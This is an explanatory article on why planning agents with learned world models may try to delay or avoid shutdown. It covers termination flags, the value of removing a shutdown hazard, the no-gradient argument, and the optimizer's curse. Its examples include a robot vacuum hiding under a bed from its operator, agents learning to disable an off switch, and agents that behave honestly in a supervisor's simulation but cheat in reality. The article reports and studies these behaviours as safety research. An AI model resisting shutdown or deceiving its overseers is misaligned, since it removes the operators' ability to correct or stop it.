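# Planners That Exploit World-Model Errors to Avoid Shutdown

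## How does shutdown enter an agent's model of the world?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The reward is a number, and the agent's designers decide what earns it. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the results of an action. An agent with a world model can use a procedure called a planner to compare several courses of action by their predicted results, then carry out only the best.

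Learned models contain errors, and a planner tends to pick plans that the model wrongly rates as good. This becomes a safety question when the model also predicts that people may switch the agent off. An agent that is off receives no more reward, so a plan that seems to delay shutdown can look better than one that simply does the job. The plan might really delay shutdown, or the model might be wrong that it would. Both cases bear on the shutdown problem described in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), in which an agent with a drive to preserve itself has an incentive to resist termination.

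### States, rewards and one planning cycle

At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and arrives in a new state. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. By a common rule of thumb, the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still matter, is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps in this example. The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward.

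A world model predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and a proposed action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, gives a general definition with a further output, d, which can stand for the end of the run. If the model represents shutdown at all, it does so through d.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the planning cycle of TD-MPC2, a leading planner for simulated robots. At every time step it works like this:

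1. The agent encodes its current observation as a list of numbers, the model's version of the present state.
2. The planner draws candidate sequences of actions, some at random and some from a policy (a learned rule that goes straight from state to action).
3. The model predicts the states and rewards that would follow from each candidate.
4. The planner adds up each candidate's discounted rewards, plus an estimate of the value of everything after the last predicted state.
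5. The best-scoring candidates guide the next batch, and the scoring repeats.
6. The planner settles on one sequence, and the agent carries out only its first action. Then the cycle starts again from the state that actually results.

Planners of this kind often look just three steps ahead and score each candidate as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q, where Q estimates all later reward. By itself, this formula counts reward past the end of a run, so the planner needs some way to represent an ending, either in the predicted steps or in Q.

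Not every agent with a world model runs this cycle when it acts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the agent uses its model to choose the next action, from background planning, in which it uses the model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. Dreamer is the best-known background planner. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained the policy of Dreamer's third version entirely on 16-step runs that the world model generated. When the agent acts, it samples from that policy "without lookahead planning".

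A decision-time planner gets a new observation at each step and can drop a plan that is going wrong. A policy trained by background planning may no longer use the model, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can retain biases from the imagined runs it was trained on. If the model was wrong about what prevents shutdown, the policy can still act on that mistake once deployed.

### Two ways to represent the end of a run

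Dreamer learns when runs end. Its model has a "continue" predictor, which Hafner and colleagues trained by logistic regression on recorded flags: 1 if the run went on, 0 if it stopped. In an imagined run the predicted flag c multiplies the discount factor:

R(t) = r(t) + γ · c(t) · [(1 − λ) · v(t) + λ · R(t+1)]

Here R is the estimated return, v is the output of a network that estimates value, and λ sets the balance between v and later imagined rewards in the estimate. A predicted 0 removes everything later from the estimate. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that without such a predictor, the agent optimises reward in states it can never reach because the run will already be over. The design is still in use. *DiffDreamer* (2026), on the control of quadrotor drones, describes the same continuation flags, and sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)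 uses the opposite flag, multiplying γ by one minus "done".

Alternatively, the designer can write the rule for when a run ends. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, supply a function that takes a state, an action and the next state and returns 1 if the run is over, so the model learns only the dynamics and rewards. This works for a walking robot because a designer can state what counts as a fall. It works less well for shutdown, because a designer can't easily write a rule that detects when the operator has become worried, as they could for a pressed stop button. Even a correct rule can give wrong endings, because in an imagined run the planner applies it to predicted states. If the model wrongly predicts that the button stays up, the imagined run will continue when it should have ended.

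A language agent's world model can represent the end of a run in the text it predicts, without a separate flag. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model that predicts the next text the agent will see. An action scores 1 if that text indicates that the task is complete and 0 if it indicates that the run ended without completion. Otherwise, a value network scores the action. Of the two text worlds used to test the method, only ScienceWorld ever indicates in its text that a run has ended, so every score in ALFWorld comes from the value network.

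A model needs examples of endings to learn to predict them. Martin and colleagues studied what happens without such examples in AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and has a single life to learn from. They proved that as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it is following falls to zero, whatever the true chance, because it only observes histories in which it lived. Dreamer-style systems avoid this problem as long as their records include many finished runs. An agent whose training data contain no shutdowns is closer to AIXI's position.

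### Termination, truncation and shutdown

Runs also stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's situation, such as an experimenter's time limit. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, calls this truncation and distinguishes it from termination. There is no further reward after termination, so the value of what follows is 0. After truncation the agent could have kept going, so the learning algorithm estimates the reward it would have earned. In the paper's example, a car has to complete a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can ignore a crash that is about to happen just past the line, whereas if it is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

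The choice changes behaviour a good deal. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. When the time limit counted as a real ending and the agent could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, which they call a "photo finish". When they treated the limit as a truncation, an agent trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

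Shutdown here means termination by people or by a mechanism they set up. An agent's records may not show it that way. If engineers log each shutdown as a truncation, the algorithm credits the agent with the reward it would have earned had nobody intervened, so shutdown does not lower its estimates of future reward. If they log it as a termination, the algorithm sets all reward after that point to zero. The planner then makes no distinction between being shut down by an operator and falling over.

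### What staying in operation is worth

How much does that zero matter? Suppose the agent earns reward r at every step, and after each step there is a probability h, the shutdown hazard, that somebody switches it off. If it survives, it is back where it started, with the same prospects one step later. Its value V therefore satisfies

V = r + γ(1 − h)V, which gives V = r / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

Take r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, so h = 0.01. Then γ(1 − h) = 0.9801, and the value of staying in operation is V = 1/0.0199, or about 50, half of the 100 it would be with no hazard. Removing the hazard permanently would therefore add about 50 to V, while suspending it for a single step would add about 0.5.

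The same risk of shutdown costs an agent more value the further ahead it looks. At the discount factor of 0.997 that Hafner and colleagues use for Dreamer, the same 1% hazard reduces the value from about 333 to 77. The formula also shows that a short-sighted planner's information about shutdown is mostly in Q. In the running example, three steps of predicted reward contribute less than 3 of the 50 points, and Q supplies the remaining 94%. An error about shutdown in Q can therefore distort the planner's value estimate even when the model predicts the next three steps perfectly.

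*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) explains why a 1% hazard has the same effect as a 1% discount. An agent that discounts by γ and faces no danger values every policy exactly as an agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. A fixed hazard h could therefore be treated as part of γ and otherwise ignored. But some plans can change h, or at least the model's prediction of it, whereas γ is the same under every plan.

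The order of events within a step can change which policy has the higher value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2 but ends the run half the time. The paper halves the weight of reward at each step and has the run end before the reward arrives. Always playing safe is then worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the agent collects its reward before the run can end, as in the formula above, the values become 2 and 2.67, so the risky policy has the higher value. With a hazard of 1%, the timing changes V only from 50.3 to 49.7.

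### Why the sign of the reward matters

If r = −1 in the same formula, V is about −50. Ending the run is still worth 0, which is now the higher value. Whether shutdown looks bad to a planner depends on whether its remaining reward is positive or negative.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a minimal test of this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the run. In the EarlyTerm+ task, every step gives a reward of +1, so the best policy is to keep moving between the first two states for as long as possible. In EarlyTerm−, every step gives a reward of −1, so the best policy is to end the run immediately.

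They used the two tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, to catch faulty algorithms. GAIL learns from an expert's demonstrations by rewarding behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from the expert's. Two implementations of it matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, because they prolonged runs whether or not that improved their score. A third implementation ended runs early in both tasks. These programs had no planner, so the result is about how ending a run affects total reward, which works the same way for a planner.

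The task comes from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), which explains why a learner might loop instead of finishing. In the paper's version, the expert walks from the first state to the second and then to a goal, which ends the run. Some versions of GAIL can only give positive rewards. At γ = 0.99, the direct route beats a detour back through the first state only if the reward for the opening step is below about 2% of the reward for the final one. The trained classifier would set that ratio at about 63%, so the learner keeps returning to the first state to collect more reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias, and calls the opposite fault, which occurs when all rewards are negative, termination bias.

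Martin and colleagues proved the corresponding theorems for an ideal agent that knows its environment exactly. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has positive value. If the reward range is shifted from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], the agent seeks death. Adding a constant to every reward ordinarily doesn't change which policy is best, but it does here because the reward after death stays fixed at 0. That 0 is implicit in their formalism, because an agent that expects no further observations behaves exactly like one that expects a permanent state with zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability in AIXI's predictions has to mean death, and propose reading it as ignorance. There is less room for that dispute when a world model marks termination with an explicit "done" flag.

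Real tasks rarely give the same reward at every step. An agent that loses 1 point per step for ten steps and then gets 100 for finishing benefits from surviving until it finishes, despite the negative rewards. Assigning zero value to the state after the end is also a design choice. Kostrikov and colleagues removed the bias by learning a reward for that state. In the running example, if that state gave a reward of 1 per step forever, V would be 100 at any hazard, and delaying shutdown would gain the agent nothing.

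### Spurious and real shutdown-delaying plans

A planner exploits its world model when it picks a plan because the model wrongly rates it above a better one. This can happen without intent, simply because the planner searches many plans whose ratings are noisy. Suppose one plan is worth 50 and the model rates it correctly, while a hundred others are each worth 45 and the model's ratings of them are off by up to 10 points either way. The highest rating among the hundred will probably be close to 55, so the planner will pick that plan.

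The errors are also unevenly spread. On ALFWorld, Gao and colleagues found that their model's predictions were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed something new. A planner that searches widely will therefore spend much of its search where the model is unreliable. Chang and colleagues found a related fault in the value estimate Q. Adding search to an agent called MR.Q made it perform worse, although its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. They attribute this to search picking actions on which Q had not been trained. They also show that a planner can fail without exploiting any error, because even with a perfect model, random search can miss the only good plan when there are too many sequences to try.

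A shutdown-delaying plan is one that the world model predicts will postpone shutdown. The plan is real if it would actually do so and spurious if it would not. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's owner switches it off every evening, and every shutdown in its records happened in the kitchen, where the owner usually is at that hour. The model therefore predicts shutdowns in the kitchen but none in the bedroom. Moving to the bedroom is a spurious plan, because the owner uses a phone app that works in any room. An agent exploited its model in a similar way in a well-known experiment with the video game Doom. If the robot's only switch were on its lid, cleaning under the bed, where the owner cannot reach, would be a real plan.

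Using the numbers from the running example, suppose that either move takes ten steps without reward, during which the usual hazard applies, and that the model predicts no hazard on arrival. Both plans then score about 82, against 50 for staying put. In reality, the trip under the bed is worth 82, but the trip to the bedroom is worth only about 41, less than staying put. The planner can't tell the two apart from their scores alone. Ensembles and uncertainty penalties, the usual remedies for model exploitation, rely on signs that a prediction is unreliable, and a correct prediction about the space under the bed may not show any.

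## Why would a planner delay shutdown if training never rewarded it for doing so?

A robot vacuum cleaner that hides under the bed to avoid being switched off must have some use for running longer. Suppose it trained in an empty hall, where an operator switched it off at random times and its actions didn't affect when. Training never rewarded it for staying on longer, so it isn't obvious why it would try to delay shutdown.

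### The no-gradient argument

Many learning algorithms improve an agent by following a gradient, which shows how small changes to the agent's parameters would affect its reward. According to the no-gradient argument, an agent that could not affect its shutdown during training gets no push from the gradient towards longer runs. Step by step:

1. In training, the chance of shutdown was the same whatever the agent did.
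2. Training strengthens a way of behaving only if it brought more reward than the alternatives.
3. No behaviour made a run longer, so none can have brought more reward by doing so.
4. A tendency that training never strengthened is unlikely to appear, especially if acting on it costs time or effort.
5. The agent will therefore have no tendency to delay shutdown, even if it later gets the chance.

In the running example, discounting and the hazard together multiply the weight on reward by 0.9801 for each further step into the future. This factor is the same after every action, so it gives the planner no reason to prefer one action over another for its effect on shutdown.

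The argument only has to show that nobody should expect resistance to shutdown by default, even if it's possible, because it would arise by accident or as a side effect of something that training did reward.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period after an action over which training directly pushes a model to care about the consequences. If training lasts six months, no update can depend on what an action leads to in the seventh month. Carlsmith draws a weaker conclusion from this than the no-gradient argument would. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could still learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time, because both goals can earn the same reward in training.

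The argument fits best when the agent's behaviour was shaped only by rewards it actually received. Policy-gradient algorithms, for example, make an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than expected. The resulting policy need not estimate how long the run will last. If the cleaner from the empty hall has such a policy and is moved to a bedroom, it will most likely just clean the bedroom.

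### What planning adds

A planner can choose an action that training never reinforced, as long as the action scores well during planning. It computes the score by multiplying each predicted reward by the predicted chance that the agent will still be running to receive it. If the model predicts a lower chance of shutdown under the bed, later rewards count for more, so going under the bed scores higher even if the planner has no separate preference for long runs.

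The model's predictions about shutdown don't have to come from reward either. A world model learns by comparing its predictions with what happened. It can learn from some recordings that people press the switch on the lid, and from others that people can't reach under low furniture, without any reward. The fourth step of the argument is therefore the weak one for planners. The tendency to delay shutdown can appear during planning, from components trained for other purposes.

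*Experiment idea RL agents evading learned shutdownability* proposes testing this with MuZero, an agent that searches through a learned model. The agent moves through a grid world where an alert sound is the signal to stop. At first, every action earns zero reward, and the agent only learns to predict what its actions do. For example, it can learn that earplugs block the alert for the rest of the run. Next, it learns to walk to goals for reward, and gets a negative reward for doing anything except standing still while the alert plays. It has no earplugs during this stage, so it is never rewarded for using them. Finally, it gets a goal and earplugs together. The predicted result is that it will put the earplugs in on its first step and then walk to the goal.

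The proposal reports no results, and it gives two reasons its prediction might fail. The agent has never had earplugs and a goal at the same time, so it might place no value on the goal when it has both. Or the model might not carry over what it learned about earplugs when there was no goal.

The proposal also suggests comparing the action that MuZero's policy network favours on its own with the one MuZero picks after searching. If the network favours walking straight to the goal and the search picks the earplugs, the no-gradient argument would hold for the network but not for the planner. Further training might remove the difference, because MuZero trains its network to imitate the search.

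### The price of removing the hazard

A planner would give up almost half its reward at every step to remove the 1% hazard of shutdown. By the value formula, staying in operation is worth about 50 with the hazard and 100 without it. With no hazard, a reward of 0.5025 per step would also give a value of about 50, so the planner would accept any permanent cut that leaves it with more than 0.5025 per step.

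In general, the largest share of reward worth giving up is γh / (1 − γ + γh). It grows with both the hazard and the agent's patience:

| Discount factor | Hazard 0.1% | Hazard 1% | Hazard 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.997 | 25% | 77% | 97% |

In the running example, the planner would also work for up to 34 steps without reward, with the usual hazard still applying, to reach a place where nobody could switch it off.

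The planner doesn't need to be confident that a plan will work. If the model gives a plan only a 10% chance of removing the hazard for good, the planner would still give up about 9% of its reward per step to try it. It would give up just as much for a plan that works only in the model. An agent that gives up half its reward for protection that doesn't exist ends up with a value of about 25, half of what it would have had if it had ignored the hazard.

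### When the planner would leave shutdown alone

These figures assume that the model predicts a lower hazard after some action, which it may not. In the empty hall the hazard was 1% whatever the cleaner did, and a model that carries this over to new places will also predict 1% under the bed, so the planner has nothing to gain by going there. This objection is strong for a model trained only on the agent's own runs, but weaker for one that has also learned from text or video, which contain plenty of evidence about people and switches.

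Even if the model's data comes only from the hall, its prediction for an unfamiliar room could be slightly off. If it predicts a hazard of 0.5% there, the value of being in that room rises from 50 to 67. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) aims for agents that act as if they are certain they can't affect the chance of shutdown, which would make the model's prediction about this irrelevant.

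Alternatively, the agent's reward may stop when the training episode ends. With 100 steps to go, removing the hazard raises the value of the rest of the episode from about 44 to 63. With ten steps to go, removing it raises that value only from 9.2 to 9.6, and after the last step it adds nothing. Such an agent still has a reason to avoid shutdown during an episode, but not after the episode is over. This doesn't hold if the engineers recorded the time limit as a truncation, because the agent then still counts reward beyond it.

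Carlsmith warns against assuming that whatever engineers call an episode is also the period that training rewards. His report describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient agents learned to take the point. Some Q-learning agents learned to give the 10 points almost 90% of the time, although their algorithm was set to ignore reward on later days. Engineers may also want a longer horizon. If they reward a model today for decisions they expect to raise profits over several years, the model can learn to pursue profits over that period.

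The planner's horizon might also be too short for shutdown to matter. A planner that looks three steps ahead and counts nothing afterwards would gain only about 0.03 points from removing the hazard, out of a total of about 3. Most short-sighted planners add the value estimate Q, so the gain also depends on how the agent learned Q. If Q came only from real runs in the empty hall, it is about 50 everywhere, even in places where nobody could switch the agent off, because all of those runs included the hazard. The planner would then count the benefit of three safe steps, about 1.5 points, and miss the other 48. The no-gradient argument therefore holds for Q in this case, but it need not hold for an agent like Dreamer, which learns its value estimates from imagined runs. If the hazard disappears in those runs, the estimates can include the full 50 points.

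### Interruptions that the agent could avoid in training

The no-gradient argument assumes that the agent's behaviour made no difference to shutdown in training. When it does make a difference, some algorithms learn to avoid interruptions and others don't. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Its designers want it to work outside, but the interruptions give it an incentive to stay indoors.

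"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. In the long run, the agent should choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The paper proves that the Q-learning algorithm has this property and that another algorithm, Sarsa, lacks it.

Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of each action in each state and update the estimate after every step. Q-learning updates towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, even if an operator is about to force a different one. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken next, so an interruption lowers its estimates for the actions that led to it.

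Orseau and Armstrong constructed an example in which Sarsa learns to avoid an operator who can interrupt it. One course of action gives a reward of 1 per step but passes through a state where the operator can intervene, while another gives 0.9 per step and never meets the operator. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interventions, they are worth 2 and 1.8. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to take the second. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates with the action it would have chosen itself.

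Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any mechanism that replaces an agent's chosen action with another. They tested Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most total reward. In a small grid world, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that updates with the agent's intended action left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it.

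In a second grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later moves random. The algorithms that had disabled the switch avoided the whisky. The ones that had left the switch alone drank it, because they take no account of damage to themselves, just as they take no account of a supervisor's interference.

A third experiment tested oversight by simulation. The agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could cheat in either for an extra point. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would cheat, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a 3-point penalty.

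- Q-learning and the modified Sarsa chose the real task, tried to cheat and got caught.
- Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody intervened, and cheated there for 1 point.
- Evolution strategies found a policy that was honest in simulation and cheated in reality, for 3 points.

Langlois and Everitt say the agents that got caught are arguably preferable, because the supervisor could see that something was wrong with the reward.

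These results depend on how the designer represents an interruption. When an interruption changes which action is taken, Q-learning ignores the supervisor because its update assumes the agent can choose its actions freely. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes treat the same interference as part of how the world responds to an action, in which case Q-learning learns to account for it. A world model that predicts an end-of-run flag represents shutdown in this second way, so Q-learning's indifference wouldn't carry over to an agent that learns from such a model.

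Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised planner. The planner goes through a list of computable world models, acts optimally for the first that fits everything it has seen, and occasionally explores at random. In any deterministic computable environment, its average shortfall from the best uninterrupted behaviour shrinks to zero, even as the operator's control becomes nearly complete. AIXI is not a good candidate for this kind of result because it doesn't explore enough to be sure of learning the best behaviour.

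So planning doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. The proof works because Orseau and Armstrong treat interruptions as part of the agent. When an operator presses the button, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, and the planner plans as if this will never happen again. If the world model predicts shutdown as an event in the environment, the proof no longer applies.

It also covers only interruptions after which the agent carries on learning, which excludes permanent shutdown. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) uses the same formal definition for drones, which it suits because their supervisors take control and then hand it back. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) classes the problem as part of corrigibility, the wider task of building advanced agents that let their creators correct them. Orseau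 and Armstrong left open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as one every night at 2am, for which an agent ought to prepare.

### Goals that training leaves open

According to the no-gradient argument, we should expect a planner to be indifferent to shutdown because training never rewarded it for delaying shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, which they represent as a reward for each state, and that this goal may differ from the one its designers intended. They call a goal "training-compatible" if it would have produced the same behaviour in training. In their example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible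 goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar state, where it can either shut itself down or go to a charging dock. Its goal gives a reward of 5 for the shutdown state, which it can enter only once, and 1 for each visit to the dock. If the discounted visits to the dock add up to 3, shutdown returns 5 and the dock returns 3, so the agent prefers to shut down. If the two rewards are swapped, the dock returns 15 and shutdown returns 1, so the agent prefers the dock. Neither state occurred in training, so the swapped goal fits the training data just as well.

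The same swap works for every state that the agent can keep returning to, provided that the discounted visits to that state add up to more than one. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% if n is 9. n is larger when the agent is more patient. For example, at a discount factor of 0.99, the swap works for any state that the agent can reach within about 460 steps and then stay in forever.

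To simplify, Krakovna and Kramar assume that there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is high. They also assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training, and that it learns a goal, which training picks at random from the goals compatible with its training.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the last of these assumptions, that all training-compatible rewards are equally likely. If you came across somebody's unattended pet albino snake, you could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. Although you have never been in this situation, the four options aren't equally likely, because you have learned about theft and snakes from other situations. Thorstad argues that today's leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't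 steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. It could likewise learn from similar cases that it should honour shutdown requests. He adds that Krakovna and Kramar don't argue that situations like the one in their theorem are common.

This is a good objection to any estimate of how likely resistance is. The theorem counts goals, and a count gives a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each one, which it almost certainly isn't. The counting result still holds, and it still shows that fitting the training data doesn't determine what an agent will do about shutdown in an unfamiliar situation.

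But generalising from experience doesn't always favour shutdown. The vacuum cleaner has learned that it earns reward for clean floors and earns none once it is off. If it applies both lessons sensibly in a new house, staying on will look better there too. Thorstad's reply works best for agents that have learned to respect shutdown requests, and tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent runs, can help identify them. He agrees that it could be worrying if current training includes little experience of such requests. The agent in the no-gradient argument has no experience that would help, because it could not influence any of the shutdowns in its training.

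## How does a planner find ways to avoid shutdown that do not exist?

In the empty hall, the hazard was 1% whatever the robot vacuum cleaner did, so a perfect model of the hall would predict 1% for every plan. A model that learns from recorded runs will be slightly off, and might predict 0.9% for one plan and 1.2% for another. These differences are errors, but the planner still favours the plans with the lowest predicted hazard.

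### Where the errors come from

If the cleaner follows one plan for 2,475 steps, the operator will switch it off about 25 times. By chance, the count could easily be 20 or 30, which would give an estimated hazard of 0.8% or 1.2%. The standard deviation of an estimate of the hazard h from n steps is √(h(1 − h)/n), or 0.002 here. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as much data.

World models usually learn one function for all states, as Dreamer's "continue" predictor does, rather than keeping a separate count for each plan. Data from one corner of the hall therefore also improves predictions for the others. But the network can also learn coincidences. If the operator happened to press the button more often while the cleaner was near the door, the network may predict a higher hazard near the door and a lower one far from it. Engineers could find a strong coincidence by checking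 the model against new runs. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is much harder to find, because shutdowns are rare and collecting enough of them takes thousands of steps.

### A thousand plans with the same true hazard

Let the planner compare 1,000 plans, each with a reward of 1 per step and a true hazard of 1%, so that each is really worth about 50. The model's hazard error for each plan has a standard deviation of 0.002, is independent of the errors for the other plans, and lasts for as long as the agent follows the plan. The lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The best-looking plan therefore has a predicted hazard of

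0.01 − 3.24 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0035

and a predicted value of

V = 1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.0035)) ≈ 74.

If the plans really are equally good, choosing this one does no harm, because the agent gets 50 with any of them. The choice is harmful when this plan earns less reward than the others. At a predicted hazard of 0.0035, a reward of 0.68 per step is enough for a predicted value of 50, so the planner would give up to about 32% of its reward at every step for protection that doesn't exist.

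For example, the cleaner could stay in the hall, where it earns 1 per step and the model estimates the hazard correctly, or move to any of 1,000 unfamiliar spots, where it would earn 0.8 per step. The model's estimate for the best-looking spot is about 59, so the cleaner goes there, but the spot's true value is 40.

In this example, each 0.001 by which the model underestimates the hazard is worth about 5% of the reward per step. The error that the planner finds grows with the number of plans it compares, but slowly:

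| Plans compared | Lowest predicted hazard | Predicted value | Share of reward worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69% | 59 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 67 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.35% | 74 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.23% | 81 | 38% |

Four times as much data for each plan would halve the errors, and with them the 32%.

That 32% is an upper limit, because it comes from comparing the best-looking spot with a place whose hazard the model predicts correctly. The runner-up among the 1,000 spots also looks safer than it is, with a predicted hazard of about 0.41%, so the planner would give up only about 4% of its reward to have the best-looking spot instead. If some of the spots require giving up little reward, the planner will probably choose one of those that looks nearly as safe.

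The longer the error lasts, the more the plan gains from it. If the model underestimated the hazard by 0.0065, the plan would gain about 0.3 points over a single step, 3 over ten steps, and 24 over an unlimited time. A brief mistake about shutdown is therefore unlikely to change what the agent does, but a mistake about a place where it can stay might.

A lasting hazard error is also hard for the agent to notice. If the model wrongly predicts that a door is open, the robot bumps into the door and the planner can try something else. But if the model predicts a 0.35% hazard per step when the true hazard is 1%, running without a shutdown makes the prediction look right. An agent has a 70% chance of running for 100 steps without a shutdown at the predicted hazard and a 37% chance at the true one, so such a run is evidence for the wrong prediction. Only a shutdown is evidence against it, and by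 then the agent can't change its plan. Engineers can still correct the model if they add the run to its training data before they restart the agent.

### The optimizer's curse

People have the same problem when they use estimates to choose between options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will tend to be too high.

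*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest case, in which three options have equal value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This average rises to 1.03 with four options, 1.54 with ten, and 3.24 with a thousand, as in the example above.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the average error can't be negative. Call the chosen option C and the best option B.

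1. C is really worth no more than B, so C's estimate exceeds C's true value by at least as much as it exceeds B's true value.
2. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, or the decision maker would have chosen B. It therefore exceeds B's true value by at least as much as B's own estimate does.
3. B's estimate is right on average, so that last difference averages zero.
4. On average, then, C's estimate is at least as high as C's true value.

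The proof requires only that each estimate is right on average; the errors don't have to be normal or independent. A hazard estimate that is right on average gives a value that is slightly too high on average, because V rises more when the hazard falls than it drops when the hazard rises by the same amount. In the running example, this adds about half a point to a typical plan's estimated value before the planner chooses. Choosing the best of 1,000 plans adds most of the other 23 points.

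The curse is worst when the options are equally good. When they differ, the best one often has the highest estimate because it is better, and its estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values to see how quickly the effect fades, but an error in the simulation made it fade too fast. Their 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations when the options are one standard deviation apart, up from 0.22 in the original paper, and 0.21 when they are two standard deviations apart, up from 0.05.

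The empty hall is the worst case because every plan there carries the same risk of shutdown. The no-gradient argument assumes this equal risk. But under that assumption, if a planner searches through a learned model and one plan looks safer than the rest, the difference comes from an error in the model.

### When plans share their errors

Errors in the estimated values of real plans are rarely independent, because many plans pass through the same rooms and all of them may depend on the same estimate of how often the operator checks in. Smith and Winkler give an example with two options of equal value, each equally likely to look better or worse than it is by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks too good, and the decision maker will pick it. If the errors are always the same, the chance is 50%, and the chosen estimate is right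 on average.

In the running example, suppose the errors of any two plans have a correlation of ρ. The part of the error that differs between plans then has a standard deviation of 0.002 × √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the share of reward the planner would give up falls from 32% to about 16%, and at 0.9 to about 10%. If the 1,000 spots lie in ten rooms and the error is the same throughout each room, the planner has only ten different estimates to choose between, and the share is 15%.

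Shared errors don't always help, because they cancel only between plans that share them. Suppose the model estimates the hazard correctly in the hall but puts it at 0.8% everywhere else. The errors at the 1,000 unfamiliar spots are perfectly correlated, but the planner would still give up 10% of its reward to leave the hall.

Errors can also be negatively correlated, which makes the disappointment larger. This can happen if engineers fit the model to match the total number of shutdowns. If the cleaner spends its time in two rooms and the model overestimates the hazard in the kitchen, it must underestimate the hazard in the bedroom for the total to match.

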